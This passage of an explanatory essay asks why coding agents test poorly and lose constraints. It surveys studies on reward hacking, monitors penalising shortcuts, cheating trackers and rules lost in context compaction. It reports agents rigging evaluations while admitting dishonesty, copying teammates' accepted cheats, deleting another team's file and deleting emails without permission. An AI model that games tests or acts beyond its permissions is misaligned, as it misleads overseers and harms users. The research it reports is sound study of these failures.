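The worker can now choose each one separately. The best *x* is still 1, and 0.1*y* − *y*²/2 is largest when *y* is 0.1.

Suppose the user needs both kinds of work, so that success equals the smaller of *x* and *y*.

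| Cost of effort | *x* | *y* | Score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate | 1 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.1 |

The scores are almost the same, and neither worker comes close to succeeding. The cases differ more when someone improves the check. If the weight on *y* rises from 0.1 to 0.9, a worker with separate costs raises *y* to 0.9, and success rises with it. A worker with shared costs still does no purposeful work, because checkable work still raises the score slightly more.

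*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls two tasks substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes that effort easier. It is unclear which term fits a coding agent's work, because testing and programming can be both. An agent that spends steps on an input generator has fewer left for the program, but a good generator makes the program's bugs easier to find.

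The model also assumes that the worker knows how the score depends on each kind of effort, can do both kinds, and prefers to do less. Language models fit this only partly. Training reinforces behaviour that has already occurred and scored well, rather than picking the best *x* and *y*, so it can't reinforce a testing technique that the language model never tries. It is also hard to identify a reason for a language model to limit its effort. A limit on time or text would be one, but in TestSuiteBench agents stopped hours before their time ran out.

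Some agents do seem to calculate whether to cheat. *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking*, a preliminary study of GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro playing tic-tac-toe and chess against a computer, describes their cheating as cost-benefit analysis. But in Luu's experiment, the agent that tested bit order with a palindrome had named bit order as a risk and audited its code, so it doesn't seem to have been trying to save effort.

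### Why developers can't simply use a better check

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. In training, a set of tests may separate good programs from bad ones at first, but stop doing so once the model finds bad programs that pass.

The Qwen team argues that a training check needs three qualities. It must be scalable, meaning cheap enough to run on a huge number of attempts. It must be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the user wants. And it must be robust, meaning that it stays faithful as the model gets better at exploiting it. The team finds that most checks have only two of these:

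| Check | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | No, they cover little of the user's intent | Relatively |
| A language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review by human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

This argument covers only the checks people use now, so it doesn't prove that a check with all three qualities is impossible. The table also overstates how well language models judge programs. When the team had a Qwen model evaluate whole programs, it often read the code without running anything, or wrote tests that were too few or too simple to find real bugs. Sometimes it repaired the program before grading it, or explained away failing tests. Better instructions raised the share of tasks in which it picked the best of up to four programs from 57.9 to 67.4 percent, but even more detailed instructions lowered it to 59.6 percent. A developer who wants to train agents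 to test well may therefore find that the available judge also tests poorly.

As the Qwen team points out, a pass-or-fail reward also can't distinguish a repair that removes the cause of a bug from a workaround that hides the symptom, if both pass. With Django's official test as the reward, the patch that left `flush()` doing nothing would have scored the same as the real repair.

### Experiments that change the reward

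The most direct way to test the training explanation is to train copies of one model with different rewards and measure something the original reward ignored. *The Verification Horizon* reports several such experiments.

In one, the team trained a Qwen-Turbo model on repair tasks with and without a monitor. The monitor checked the record of each attempt for shortcuts, such as looking up the project's real fix, and reduced the reward when it found one. The table shows averages over three repair benchmarks, and the last row is the sum of the other two.

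| | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the last row would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, although it solved far fewer tasks legitimately. Late in training, that model's legitimate passes fell sharply while its overall pass rate could stay high. This is good evidence that rewarding only the result can make a model worse at the real task. The size of the effect is less certain, because the same monitor was used to set the penalty and to count the shortcuts. A shortcut the monitor missed would count as a legitimate pass, though the team kept adding newly discovered shortcuts to its list.

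The monitor mostly looked for agents obtaining answers they weren't supposed to have, so an agent that wrote one weak test and stopped would not have triggered it.

In 30 percent of the training attempts the team reviewed, the agent fitted its program too closely to the tests it could see, which is closer to the behaviour the Hacker News commenter described. Those attempts passed 51.6 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent overall, so this habit doesn't seem to have earned extra reward. Hard tasks may cause both the habit and the failures, so the comparison doesn't show that training discourages it. Attempts in which the agent retrieved an existing solution passed 72.3 percent of the time, so training is more likely to have reinforced retrieval.

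In a second experiment, the team trained models to write web pages and scored the pages with different judges. Some judges used screenshots or source code, while another operated the page in a browser. Models trained with the screenshot or source-code judges wrote longer and longer code, which raised their scores without making the pages better, although nobody had meant to reward length. With the browser-based judge, code length stayed stable and the models did better on test tasks.

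In a third experiment, the team used senior engineers' reactions to a coding assistant at work. A language model labelled each of their replies as approving, neutral or disapproving. The team then trained one copy of the model to imitate everything the assistant had done, and another to favour what the engineers had approved and avoid what they had rejected. The second copy did better on all five benchmarks, scoring 28.1 percent on one internal benchmark where the first scored 14.8. A signal closer to what users want therefore helped even on tasks that tests can score. Of the engineers' complaints, 56.6 percent concerned errors in execution and 21.1 percent misunderstandings, so losing track of the request was probably not the most common problem.

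Comparisons between finished models are weaker evidence, because the models differ in many ways. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. DeepSeek-R1-Zero took shortcuts most often, in 13.9 percent of cases. DeepSeek-V3 is a useful comparison, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no shortcuts, and Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, so the method doesn't always produce the behaviour.

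Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview with its base model, which was trained only to predict text. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, signs of cheating on tasks increased more between the two than any other kind of misbehaviour. At least part of the increase came from specific training data that reinforced related behaviour. Training after the base stage includes more than reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of automatic checks.

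These experiments support the claim that a reward for passing can encourage shortcuts. None of them measured whether that reward also makes a model worse at testing its own programs.

### Habits learned from human code

The rival explanation is that models learn the pattern by imitating public code, without any reward. Most tests in that code are small and use a few fixed inputs, and a model trained to predict it will write similar ones. Yossi Kreinin suggested this to Luu, arguing that software testing is so poor that agents falling back on what they learned from it should be expected to test badly.

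Luu, speculating from outside the AI laboratories, guesses that they have not trained their models to test effectively. Agents have become good at making well-defined pieces of code run faster, which Luu attributes to how easily laboratories can create training tasks in which speed is measured. Luu thinks the same approach should work for testing, and that laboratories may not have tried it because few people know the effective techniques. But Luu allows that testing may be harder to turn into training tasks than it looks.

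ChatGPT pointed Luu to three papers as evidence against the guess, but Luu objected that the researchers had trained models to write ordinary unit tests, which might strengthen the bad habit. The mutation score on hidden mutants might be a better reward, though it would still be a proxy. Egashira and colleagues caution that their way of selecting mutants may favour ones that only a particular input exposes, and a model trained on such mutants might learn to guess those inputs without getting better at finding ordinary bugs.

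Imitation alone doesn't explain everything agents do. In the comparison by Pasternak and colleagues, Claude Code wrote far more tests than people did. Agents' habits also change faster than people's. GPT-6 Astra was much better at fuzzing than GPT-5.6 Sol, and human testing is very unlikely to have improved that much between the two models. However, the newer model may have learned more from the same examples.

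Imitation and reward may each explain part of the pattern. Imitating human code would give a model its initial testing habits, which reinforcement learning would then change or leave alone. In the two-task model, purposeful work would fall toward zero if both tasks draw on the same limited effort, but would stay roughly where the weak reward puts it if they don't. Luu's guess depends only on the second, milder effect, in which testing doesn't improve because nobody rewards good testing.

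A laboratory could separate these possibilities by measuring how well a model tests code immediately before and after reinforcement learning. If its tests got worse, the reward would be the likely cause. If they stayed about the same, the weakness probably came from human code. If they improved but remained weak, the indirect reward for finding bugs was helping, but not enough.

Reinforcement learning also makes a model a better programmer, which complicates the comparison. The model's mutation score could rise even if it had become quicker to stop testing. To check for this, the laboratory could also tell both versions exactly which input matters and see whether they can write the test. If the later version wrote better tests than the earlier one only when told what to test, training would have improved its skill but not its habits. A third copy, rewarded for catching hidden faults, would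 show how much of the weakness a different reward can remove.

### Do models that rarely cheat still write weak tests?

Knowingly gaming a test is a different problem from trusting a weak one. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* tested four models on coding tasks that were sometimes impossible. Agents often rigged the evaluation to make the tests pass, even when the prompt prohibited it, and often acknowledged that they were being dishonest. They knew what the user wanted, whereas the agent with the palindrome apparently believed that its test was sufficient.

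Cheating also depends on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests is accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. The models received no training in between, so a high cheating rate does not directly measure the effect of training.

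Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often agents based on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8 percent. Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent of runs, so rates can differ greatly within one company. Small differences mean little, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, is 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

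Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it as cheating. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of built software deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. It may have cheated knowingly, or it may have satisfied the obvious part of the request and overlooked the rest. The tracker's figures may therefore include some of the behaviour the Hacker News commenter had in mind.

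AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, used a narrower definition in its cybersecurity tests, counting an agent as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute concluded the details of a model's training, not just its capability, strongly affect how it cheats. This supports the training explanation for rule-breaking, but the tests did not examine how well agents checked their own work.

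Few models appear in studies of both cheating and testing. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate, but TestSuiteBench evaluated the earlier GPT-6 Astra, whose tests missed about half of the mutants. Nobody has published how well GPT-6.2 Astra writes tests. If it does no better than the earlier version, a model that almost never cheats can still write weak tests.

Two models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, appear in both Gray Swan's runs and TestSuiteBench. Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs, and it wrote stronger tests in TestSuiteBench than Gemini 3.8 Flash did. But two models are too few to establish a connection between cheating and test strength, and Opus 5 may have written stronger tests because it is more capable.

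Deliberate cheating is a poor explanation for the misses in TestSuiteBench. The agents never saw the mutants and, as Egashira and colleagues note, couldn't tell which requirements the mutants would violate, so an agent could do well only by testing the whole specification. Penalties like the Qwen team's can teach a model not to look up answers, but they don't reward it for trying a second file.

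## Do agents lose constraints as a task gets longer?

The Hacker News commenter described agents as losing track of a constraint, which may be literally true. An agent could start with the right goal and lose track of it as it works, regardless of the habits it learned in training.

An agent's only memory of a task is its context and any files it can reopen. The context is the text available to the model at a given step, including the user's instructions, the agent's earlier messages and the output of its commands. Each model can process only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. When a long task approaches this limit, most coding agents use compaction, in which a model summarizes the work so far and the summary replaces the history.

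Suppose a user writes "keep duplicates" at the start of a long session, and the agent later delivers a sorting function that drops them. The instruction may still have been in the context but had too little influence, or compaction may have deleted it. A decline in performance over a long task doesn't show which happened. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) points out that a long task can have a short context if the software summarizes often.

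### When the rule is still in the context

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) describes 4,416 trials in which 12 models debugged a simulated web application. Each turn consisted of one user message and the model's response. In the second turn, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points or the word "however". At a turn between the 5th and the 25th, the user asked for a detailed incident report, and a program checked it against all eight rules.

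The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 followed three of the rules. Each figure is based on 30 trials. For the last column, the model also had descriptions of 20 extra tools in its context.

| Turn | Included incident number | No code blocks | No bullet points | No bullet points, with extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 73% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 93% | 53% | 53% |
| 13 | 100% | 73% | 37% | 37% |
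| 16 | 100% | 77% | 33% | 43% |
| 20 | 100% | 80% | 27% | 33% |
| 25 | 100% | 53% | 20% | 20% |

Between turn 5 and turn 16, the number of reports without bullet points fell from 22 of 30 to 10 of 30, while every report included the incident number.

The extra tools were for managing cloud computers and added about 10,000 tokens. To separate the effect of length from the effect of content, Gamage gave two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, a further version with neutral tool descriptions of similar length. Length accounted for 38 percent of the additional failures in Gemini and none in Llama, so content seems to have mattered more.

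But across about 4,000 trials, the number of tokens in the context predicted failure, while the number of turns did not. These two findings are hard to reconcile, and Mistral's results don't resolve the conflict. From turn 10 onward, Mistral broke the bullet-point rule about as often without the 10,000 extra tokens as with them. It never received the neutral descriptions, so the cause of its decline is unclear.

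Gamage reports results for individual rules from only four models, and the pattern varies among them. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60 percent at turn 5 to 10 percent at turn 25, while Nemotron 120B's went up and down. Gemma 4 31B showed no decay and broke the rule in only two of 363 trials. Models didn't always follow requirements either. Qwen left out a required closing tag in more than half of its reports at every length. Compliance with most of the other prohibitions barely fell. The two prohibitions that showed clear decay, on bullet points and code blocks, go against how models usually format a technical report.

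Gamage's explanation is that the rule receives less of the model's attention as text accumulates. Attention is the mechanism that weighs the different parts of the context. The study did not measure it, and commercial services don't reveal it. Models may also copy their own earlier responses. Each response that includes the incident number is an example for the next one, and so is each response that uses bullet points. The formatting rules stand in for more important ones, but nobody has shown that "never reveal a password" would decay at the same rate. Several of the models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, were also old.

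*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven newer models in Claude Code on software development projects of 5 to 10 turns, with an average of 13 constraints to check per turn. Claude Opus 4.6 met 82.4 percent of the constraints in the first two turns and 76.2 percent in turns 9 and 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell much further, from 81.6 to 58.2 percent.

Part of the decline may come from later turns being harder. Users changed some of their earlier constraints, and agents followed changed constraints less well than new ones. Only the longer projects reached turn 9, so the early and late scores come from partly different projects. Over time, agents kept following constraints in a project's policy file better than those in the user's messages.

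Opus 4.6 met 90.2 percent of the functional requirements in the final projects, but an average of 78.6 percent of the constraints. The constraints included how to name things, which tools to use and when to run tests, so someone who only tried out the finished program would miss many of the violations.

### Drifting away from a rule

An agent can also abandon a rule without forgetting it. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming tasks in random order and kept a rule in the agents' standing instructions throughout. In some runs, the code contained comments with arguments against the rule.

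In one experiment, GPT-5 mini's rule was to save time by relying on an earlier login check instead of repeating it, while the comments contained arguments for security. A language model judging the runs found deliberate violations in none of them at the first task and in all ten by the ninth. The models drifted mostly toward security and privacy, which they seem to favour anyway. GPT-5 mini evidently hadn't lost the rule, since its plans included breaking it. It also encountered more of these comments as it worked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a longer task from that of repeated persuasion.

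A smaller result looks more like forgetting. A different rule required agents to write test passwords directly into the code. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke this rule more often as the run went on, even without comments opposing it, and the judge found no matching evidence of intent. Saebo and colleagues suggest these violations may be plain failures to follow the instruction.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models resisted pressure to abandon a goal over 30 steps of simulated stock trading. But when the same models were given a history to continue in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted from the goal, several drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 stayed on its goal consistently across the experiments. The other models' drift supports the idea that models copy what they see in the history. A coding agent that writes a few poor tests early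 in a session might therefore write more of them, although the simulation involved no programming.

### When a summary leaves the rule out

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) placed 20 project constraints in an 88-turn conversation. Each constraint departed from common practice. For example, one set a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. They then had a model summarize the conversation, added more work, and summarized again.

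| Rounds of summarizing | Constraints preserved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 46% |

When a constraint disappeared, the model went back to the common default without expressing any doubt. For example, a user who had asked for seven retries would get three, which looks sensible to anyone who doesn't remember the request.

The summaries were very short, which makes these losses less surprising. By the third round, the text had shrunk by a factor of 31, which would reduce a 23,000-character conversation to about 740 characters, or 37 characters per constraint if the summary contained nothing else. Zahn and Chana also propose a competing way to store facts, so they have an interest in showing that summaries work badly.

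*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether losing a rule changes what an agent does. During the session, the agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. Seven models each did nine such tasks three times. With the full history, they never broke the rule. After one round of compaction, they broke it in 30 percent of runs, compared with 47 percent when they had never received the rule.

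Chen then tested whether the missing rule was the cause, using the model GLM-5.1:

| What the model saw | Runs in which it broke the rule |
|---|---|
| The full history of about 5,900 tokens, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary without the rule | 60% |
| The same summary with the rule put back | 0% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the rule is present, which is good evidence that deleting the rule caused the violations. But 5,900 tokens is short for a coding session, so agents could still follow a visible rule less often in a longer context.

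The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7 percent of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53 percent when it used DeepSeek's. A user could therefore blame an agent for ignoring an instruction that it never received. Repeated compaction raised the violation rate from 0 to 78 percent over four rounds.

Compaction affected company-specific rules most, raising violations of them by 50 percentage points, compared with six for general safety rules. A model will usually refuse to disclose someone's social security number even without a rule, but it can't know that a company requires approval for purchases above $100 unless it is told. The constraints that matter most are the ones the agent can't guess, as in Zahn and Chana's test.

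The 30 percent figure probably overstates the problem in ordinary use, because Chen kept the summaries short on purpose. With a limit of 300 words, 88 percent of the rules survived, compared with 23 percent at 15 words. Compaction also had no effect on rules in the system message, which holds standing instructions and stayed outside the summary.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss when an agent reviewed an email inbox. The user asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. The compaction summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with violations. In the other two, the agent deleted emails even though the summary had kept the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction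 after compaction, the agent still violated it in 13 sessions, so an agent can also break a rule that is present in its context.

The same researchers collected 126 constraints from bug reports and other requests on GitHub. They then had several models and other tools compact the histories of coding agents that had worked on those requests. None of the models or tools kept more than 28.6 percent of the constraints. Some of the constraints may no longer have mattered by the end of a run, so leaving them out wasn't necessarily a mistake.

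### Why benchmark scores can hide the loss

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined real sessions between developers and coding agents. Summaries of the sessions kept 93.8 percent of the requirements for what to build, but dropped 35.9 percent of the instructions about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. If a developer asks for a new export button and adds "don't touch the database", a summary is therefore much more likely to drop the second instruction than the first.

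The researchers also used ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program it can run but whose code it cannot see. The task has three rules: the agent must not copy the original, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

This hardly showed in the agents' scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can read about a million tokens at once, scored similarly whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with earlier compaction on one benchmark, PaperBench, where it scored 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or later.

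Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover much of what a summary omits by rereading its files, which contain the program and the results so far. But a user's instruction may exist only in the conversation. Benchmarks usually keep the same goal, while a real user changes the request along the way. A benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an agent still has all of its instructions.

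### Breakdowns that don't follow the context

Long tasks can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to how full the context is. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine business for many days, and each could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling on average 51 days after its context filled up, and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. If a full context caused the breakdowns, agents should have stopped selling at around the time it filled up.

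Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. This is weak evidence either way, because with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.75. The individual runs are more informative. Agents often assumed that an order had arrived before it had, failed to stock the machine, and then pursued the wrong problem. One believed its business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. These agents misunderstood their situation, and remembering their instructions better would not necessarily have corrected that. GPT-4o mini also did worse when it could see more of its history. All of these models are now old, and none were writing software.

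But forgetting does seem to become more common as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 3,100 runs on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks. Planning errors and memory failures, including forgotten constraints, became the main causes of failure as the tasks required more steps. A language model identified these causes, and the researchers compared its labels with human ones on 40 runs.

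### Can forgetting explain the weak tests?

Luu's fuzzing runs look somewhat like Gamage's results, because the agents followed the instruction to run a fuzzer but failed to avoid inputs that the decoder would reject at once. This comparison is an inference, since none of the studies of forgetting measured how well agents use a testing technique. The cases also differ in an important way, because Gamage's models had read a rule against bullet points, whereas Luu's short prompts never told the agents to avoid useless inputs. Luu's agents therefore had no such instruction to forget, though they could have forgotten what the Zstd specification says about valid files.

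Luu does not report that agents use a technique well at first and worse later, as they should if forgetting were the whole cause. Agents told to use Hegel wrote their few simple properties just after reading its documentation, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how the library works. But they had already done a lot of other work, and might have forgotten details of the specification by then. The agent that tested bit order with a palindrome had named bit order as a risk, so it had not forgotten that either.

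Shorter tasks provide stronger evidence that agents can miss constraints without a long session. In SpecGuardBench, agents often failed to write a faithful check even for a single requirement, which they had little opportunity to lose. Models can also miss a constraint in a one-line question, where there is no earlier work to distract them.

TestSuiteBench provides less clear evidence. Agents tended to score lower on longer specifications. This could be because requirements lose influence when there is more text, but longer specifications also contain more behaviour to test. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote better tests at higher reasoning effort, even though the extra reasoning presumably added text to the context. If length were the main problem, its tests should have got worse.

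Forgetting better explains broken instructions, such as the rule against changing existing code in the case Al Hasan and Biswas describe. Summaries often drop this kind of instruction, and the finished program may not show that it is missing. But the agent may also have ignored an instruction that was still in its context, so an investigator would need to check what the context contained when the agent changed the file.

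To test this directly for fuzzing, researchers could stop an agent just before it writes its first fuzzer and give a fresh copy of the same model the decoder, the specification and the original request. If the fresh copy generated structured inputs much more often than the original agent, the long history would be the cause. If it also sent random bytes, the cause would have to be the model itself or something missing from the request.

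## Why do models miss a constraint in a one-line question?

Forgetting can't explain a mistake on a question that fits on one line. In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. All four recommended walking (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*). But the car has to be at the car wash, so the right answer is to drive.

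The distance is the salient part of the question, where salience is how strongly a piece of information in the context influences what a model does next. The user doesn't mention the decisive constraint, that the car must be there, because it is so obvious.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question once, and 42 of the 53 chose walking. When asked ten more times, five models were right every time and 33 never were. Many people also got it wrong. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5 percent correctly chose driving, and only seven of the models did better than that.

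A model could give the right answer without taking the car into account. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving on the grounds that producing the food that fuels a walk causes pollution. In all ten repeat runs, it gave the same argument but recommended walking.

### Weighing a constraint or treating it as a condition

A model can take the constraint into account and still get the answer wrong. Suppose the car wash being nearby adds 10 points towards walking and the need for the car subtracts 5, so the total still favours walking by 5 points. If the model instead treated the constraint as a condition every answer must meet, the distance would be irrelevant, because walking leaves the car unwashed however close the car wash is.

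| Distance | Points for nearness | Constraint weighed (subtract 5) | Constraint as a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 10 | 5, so walk | Drive |
| 500 m | 7 | 2, so walk | Drive |
| 2 km | 3 | −2, so drive | Drive |

At 2 km both methods give the right answer, so a single correct answer can't show which one a model uses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore varied the distance in *The Model Says Walk*. They tested seven publicly downloadable models on six phrasings each of the car wash errand and two similar ones: filling the tank at a petrol station 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away.

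The models did not write out an answer. The researchers added the word "Final:" after the question and compared the probabilities that the model would continue with WALK or DRIVE:

score = log *p*(WALK) − log *p*(DRIVE)

A positive score favours walking, and a score of 2.3 means the model is about ten times as likely to say WALK as DRIVE. Six of the models together preferred the right answer on 9 of 108 prompts, while the seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred it on 16 of 18. The tyre errand is debatable, since driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea, and the same paper elsewhere gives it as an example of a violated precondition. Excluding that errand widens the gap, to 3 of 72 for the six models and 12 of 12 for GPT-OSS-120B.

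Li and colleagues then placed the car wash at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about going to a coffee shop, where the answer should depend on the distance. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Coffee: first distance at which it prefers driving | Car wash: first distance at which it prefers driving |
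|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | None up to 100 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

The need to bring the car lowered the scores by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 points, depending on the model, but they still fell with distance much as they did for coffee. The correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80 for every model and errand. GPT-OSS-120B got the car wash right because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

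The researchers describe the reduction as roughly constant, but it varied more than that for some models. For Qwen3-8B it was 8.8 points at 10 metres but averaged 4.9. A model that treated the constraint as a condition would choose driving at every distance, whereas the six failing models changed their answer from walking to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. A high correlation alone would not rule out a condition, since a model could always choose driving and still become more confident as the distance grows.

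Li and colleagues also replaced one cue at a time, either the distance or the goal, with a blank, a vaguer phrase or a contradictory one such as "100km away from my home". On the car wash question, every change to the distance moved every model towards driving. Changes to the goal generally had smaller effects, and not always in the same direction. The size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement. For Qwen3-8B, changing the distance had about 8 times the effect of changing the goal when the new phrase was vague, and 38 times when it was contradictory. The distance experiment is stronger evidence because it doesn't need these replacements.

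These scores come from one-word answers without any reasoning, so they are a poor guide to what the models would tell a user. GPT-OSS-20B chose walking 100 kilometres for coffee, which it probably wouldn't recommend if it reasoned first. GPT-OSS-120B did well on the one-word answers but was right in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs, where models also had to give a reason.

### Applying a constraint that isn't there

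A model could also answer "drive" because driving is usually the safer answer to such questions. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the constraint. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. A model that responds to the constraint should answer the two questions differently.

Ten models answered each question seven times in July 2026. In 16 of the pairs, the constraint was that an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. The table shows five of the models.

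| Model | Right when an object must be there | Right when any constraint applies | Wrongly applied a missing constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 99% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28% | 80% | 39% |

Human raters wrongly applied a missing constraint about 10 percent of the time. That figure somewhat understates human error, because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed.

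Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint in the ordinary questions, but when the questions were edited to remove the constraint, 18 percent of its answers still acted as if it applied. Its perfect score on the ordinary questions therefore overstates how well it can tell whether a constraint is present. GPT-5.4 failed more than half the time when the constraint was that an object had to be present, but it was right every time on the other kinds of constraint.

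### How newer models do

By May 2026, the answer often depended on whether a model could reason before replying. chorrocks's *The Carwash Test, Part II* asked a version of the question once in each mode of many chat products. With thinking mode off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all said to walk. Their answers were identical word for word, so they may have a common source and shouldn't count as four independent failures. With thinking mode on, all but GPT-5.4 said to drive. Claude Opus 4.7 answered correctly, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three of its modes. Smaller models also still failed. In a later poll of 35 models, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 chose walking and 12 driving.

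More reasoning doesn't always help with questions of this kind. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 short puzzles. Five had an unstated physical constraint, such as one about whether to walk or drive to return a rental car across the street, and the models averaged 40 percent on those five. Across all the puzzles, extended thinking raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by only about 3 percentage points.

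The original question is also no longer a clean test, because it became famous and newer models may have seen the answer in training. Unfamiliar questions are still difficult for some of them. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, call the wider problem salience bias, in which details such as numbers draw a model into a calculation while it overlooks something the task requires. They wrote 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers to make each one look like an ordinary planning problem. A model passes if it says the request is impossible and declines to produce a plan.

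Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models, at 54.8 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5 percent. The lowest score was 8.8 percent. These figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote the requests and selected those that a strong model got wrong. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so it is unclear how well the newest coding agents would do.

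Pass rates were lower for requests with more numbers, but those requests may also have been harder in other ways. Li and colleagues provide a better comparison because they tested three versions of each of 19 scenarios. Average accuracy rose from 70.0 percent with a strong cue, such as a car wash just outside the front door, to 84.3 percent with a weak one, such as a car wash two miles away.

In some of the failures in Wu's test, the model noticed the problem but went along with the request anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0 percent of cases and passed in only 27.1 percent. When the researchers pointed out the problem to four models that had gone along with such requests, or asked about the underlying fact on its own, the models answered correctly more than 90 percent of the time. This suggests that models can know a fact without acting on it. But the models had already noticed the problem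 in these cases, so the result is weak evidence about cases where they never mentioned it.

### Stating the goal before the answer

Jo tested whether a different prompt would help Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered the bare car wash question wrongly in all 20 attempts. Telling the model where the car was parked, along with other facts about the user, raised its success rate to 30 percent. Jo then had the model use STAR, a framework for answering job interview questions, to describe the situation, task, action and result in that order. This raised the success rate to 85 percent without adding any facts.

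Jo attributes the improvement to the "task" step. In all 17 successful attempts, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task in terms of the person. Once the model had written that the car must get there, the constraint was part of the text it used to produce its answer.

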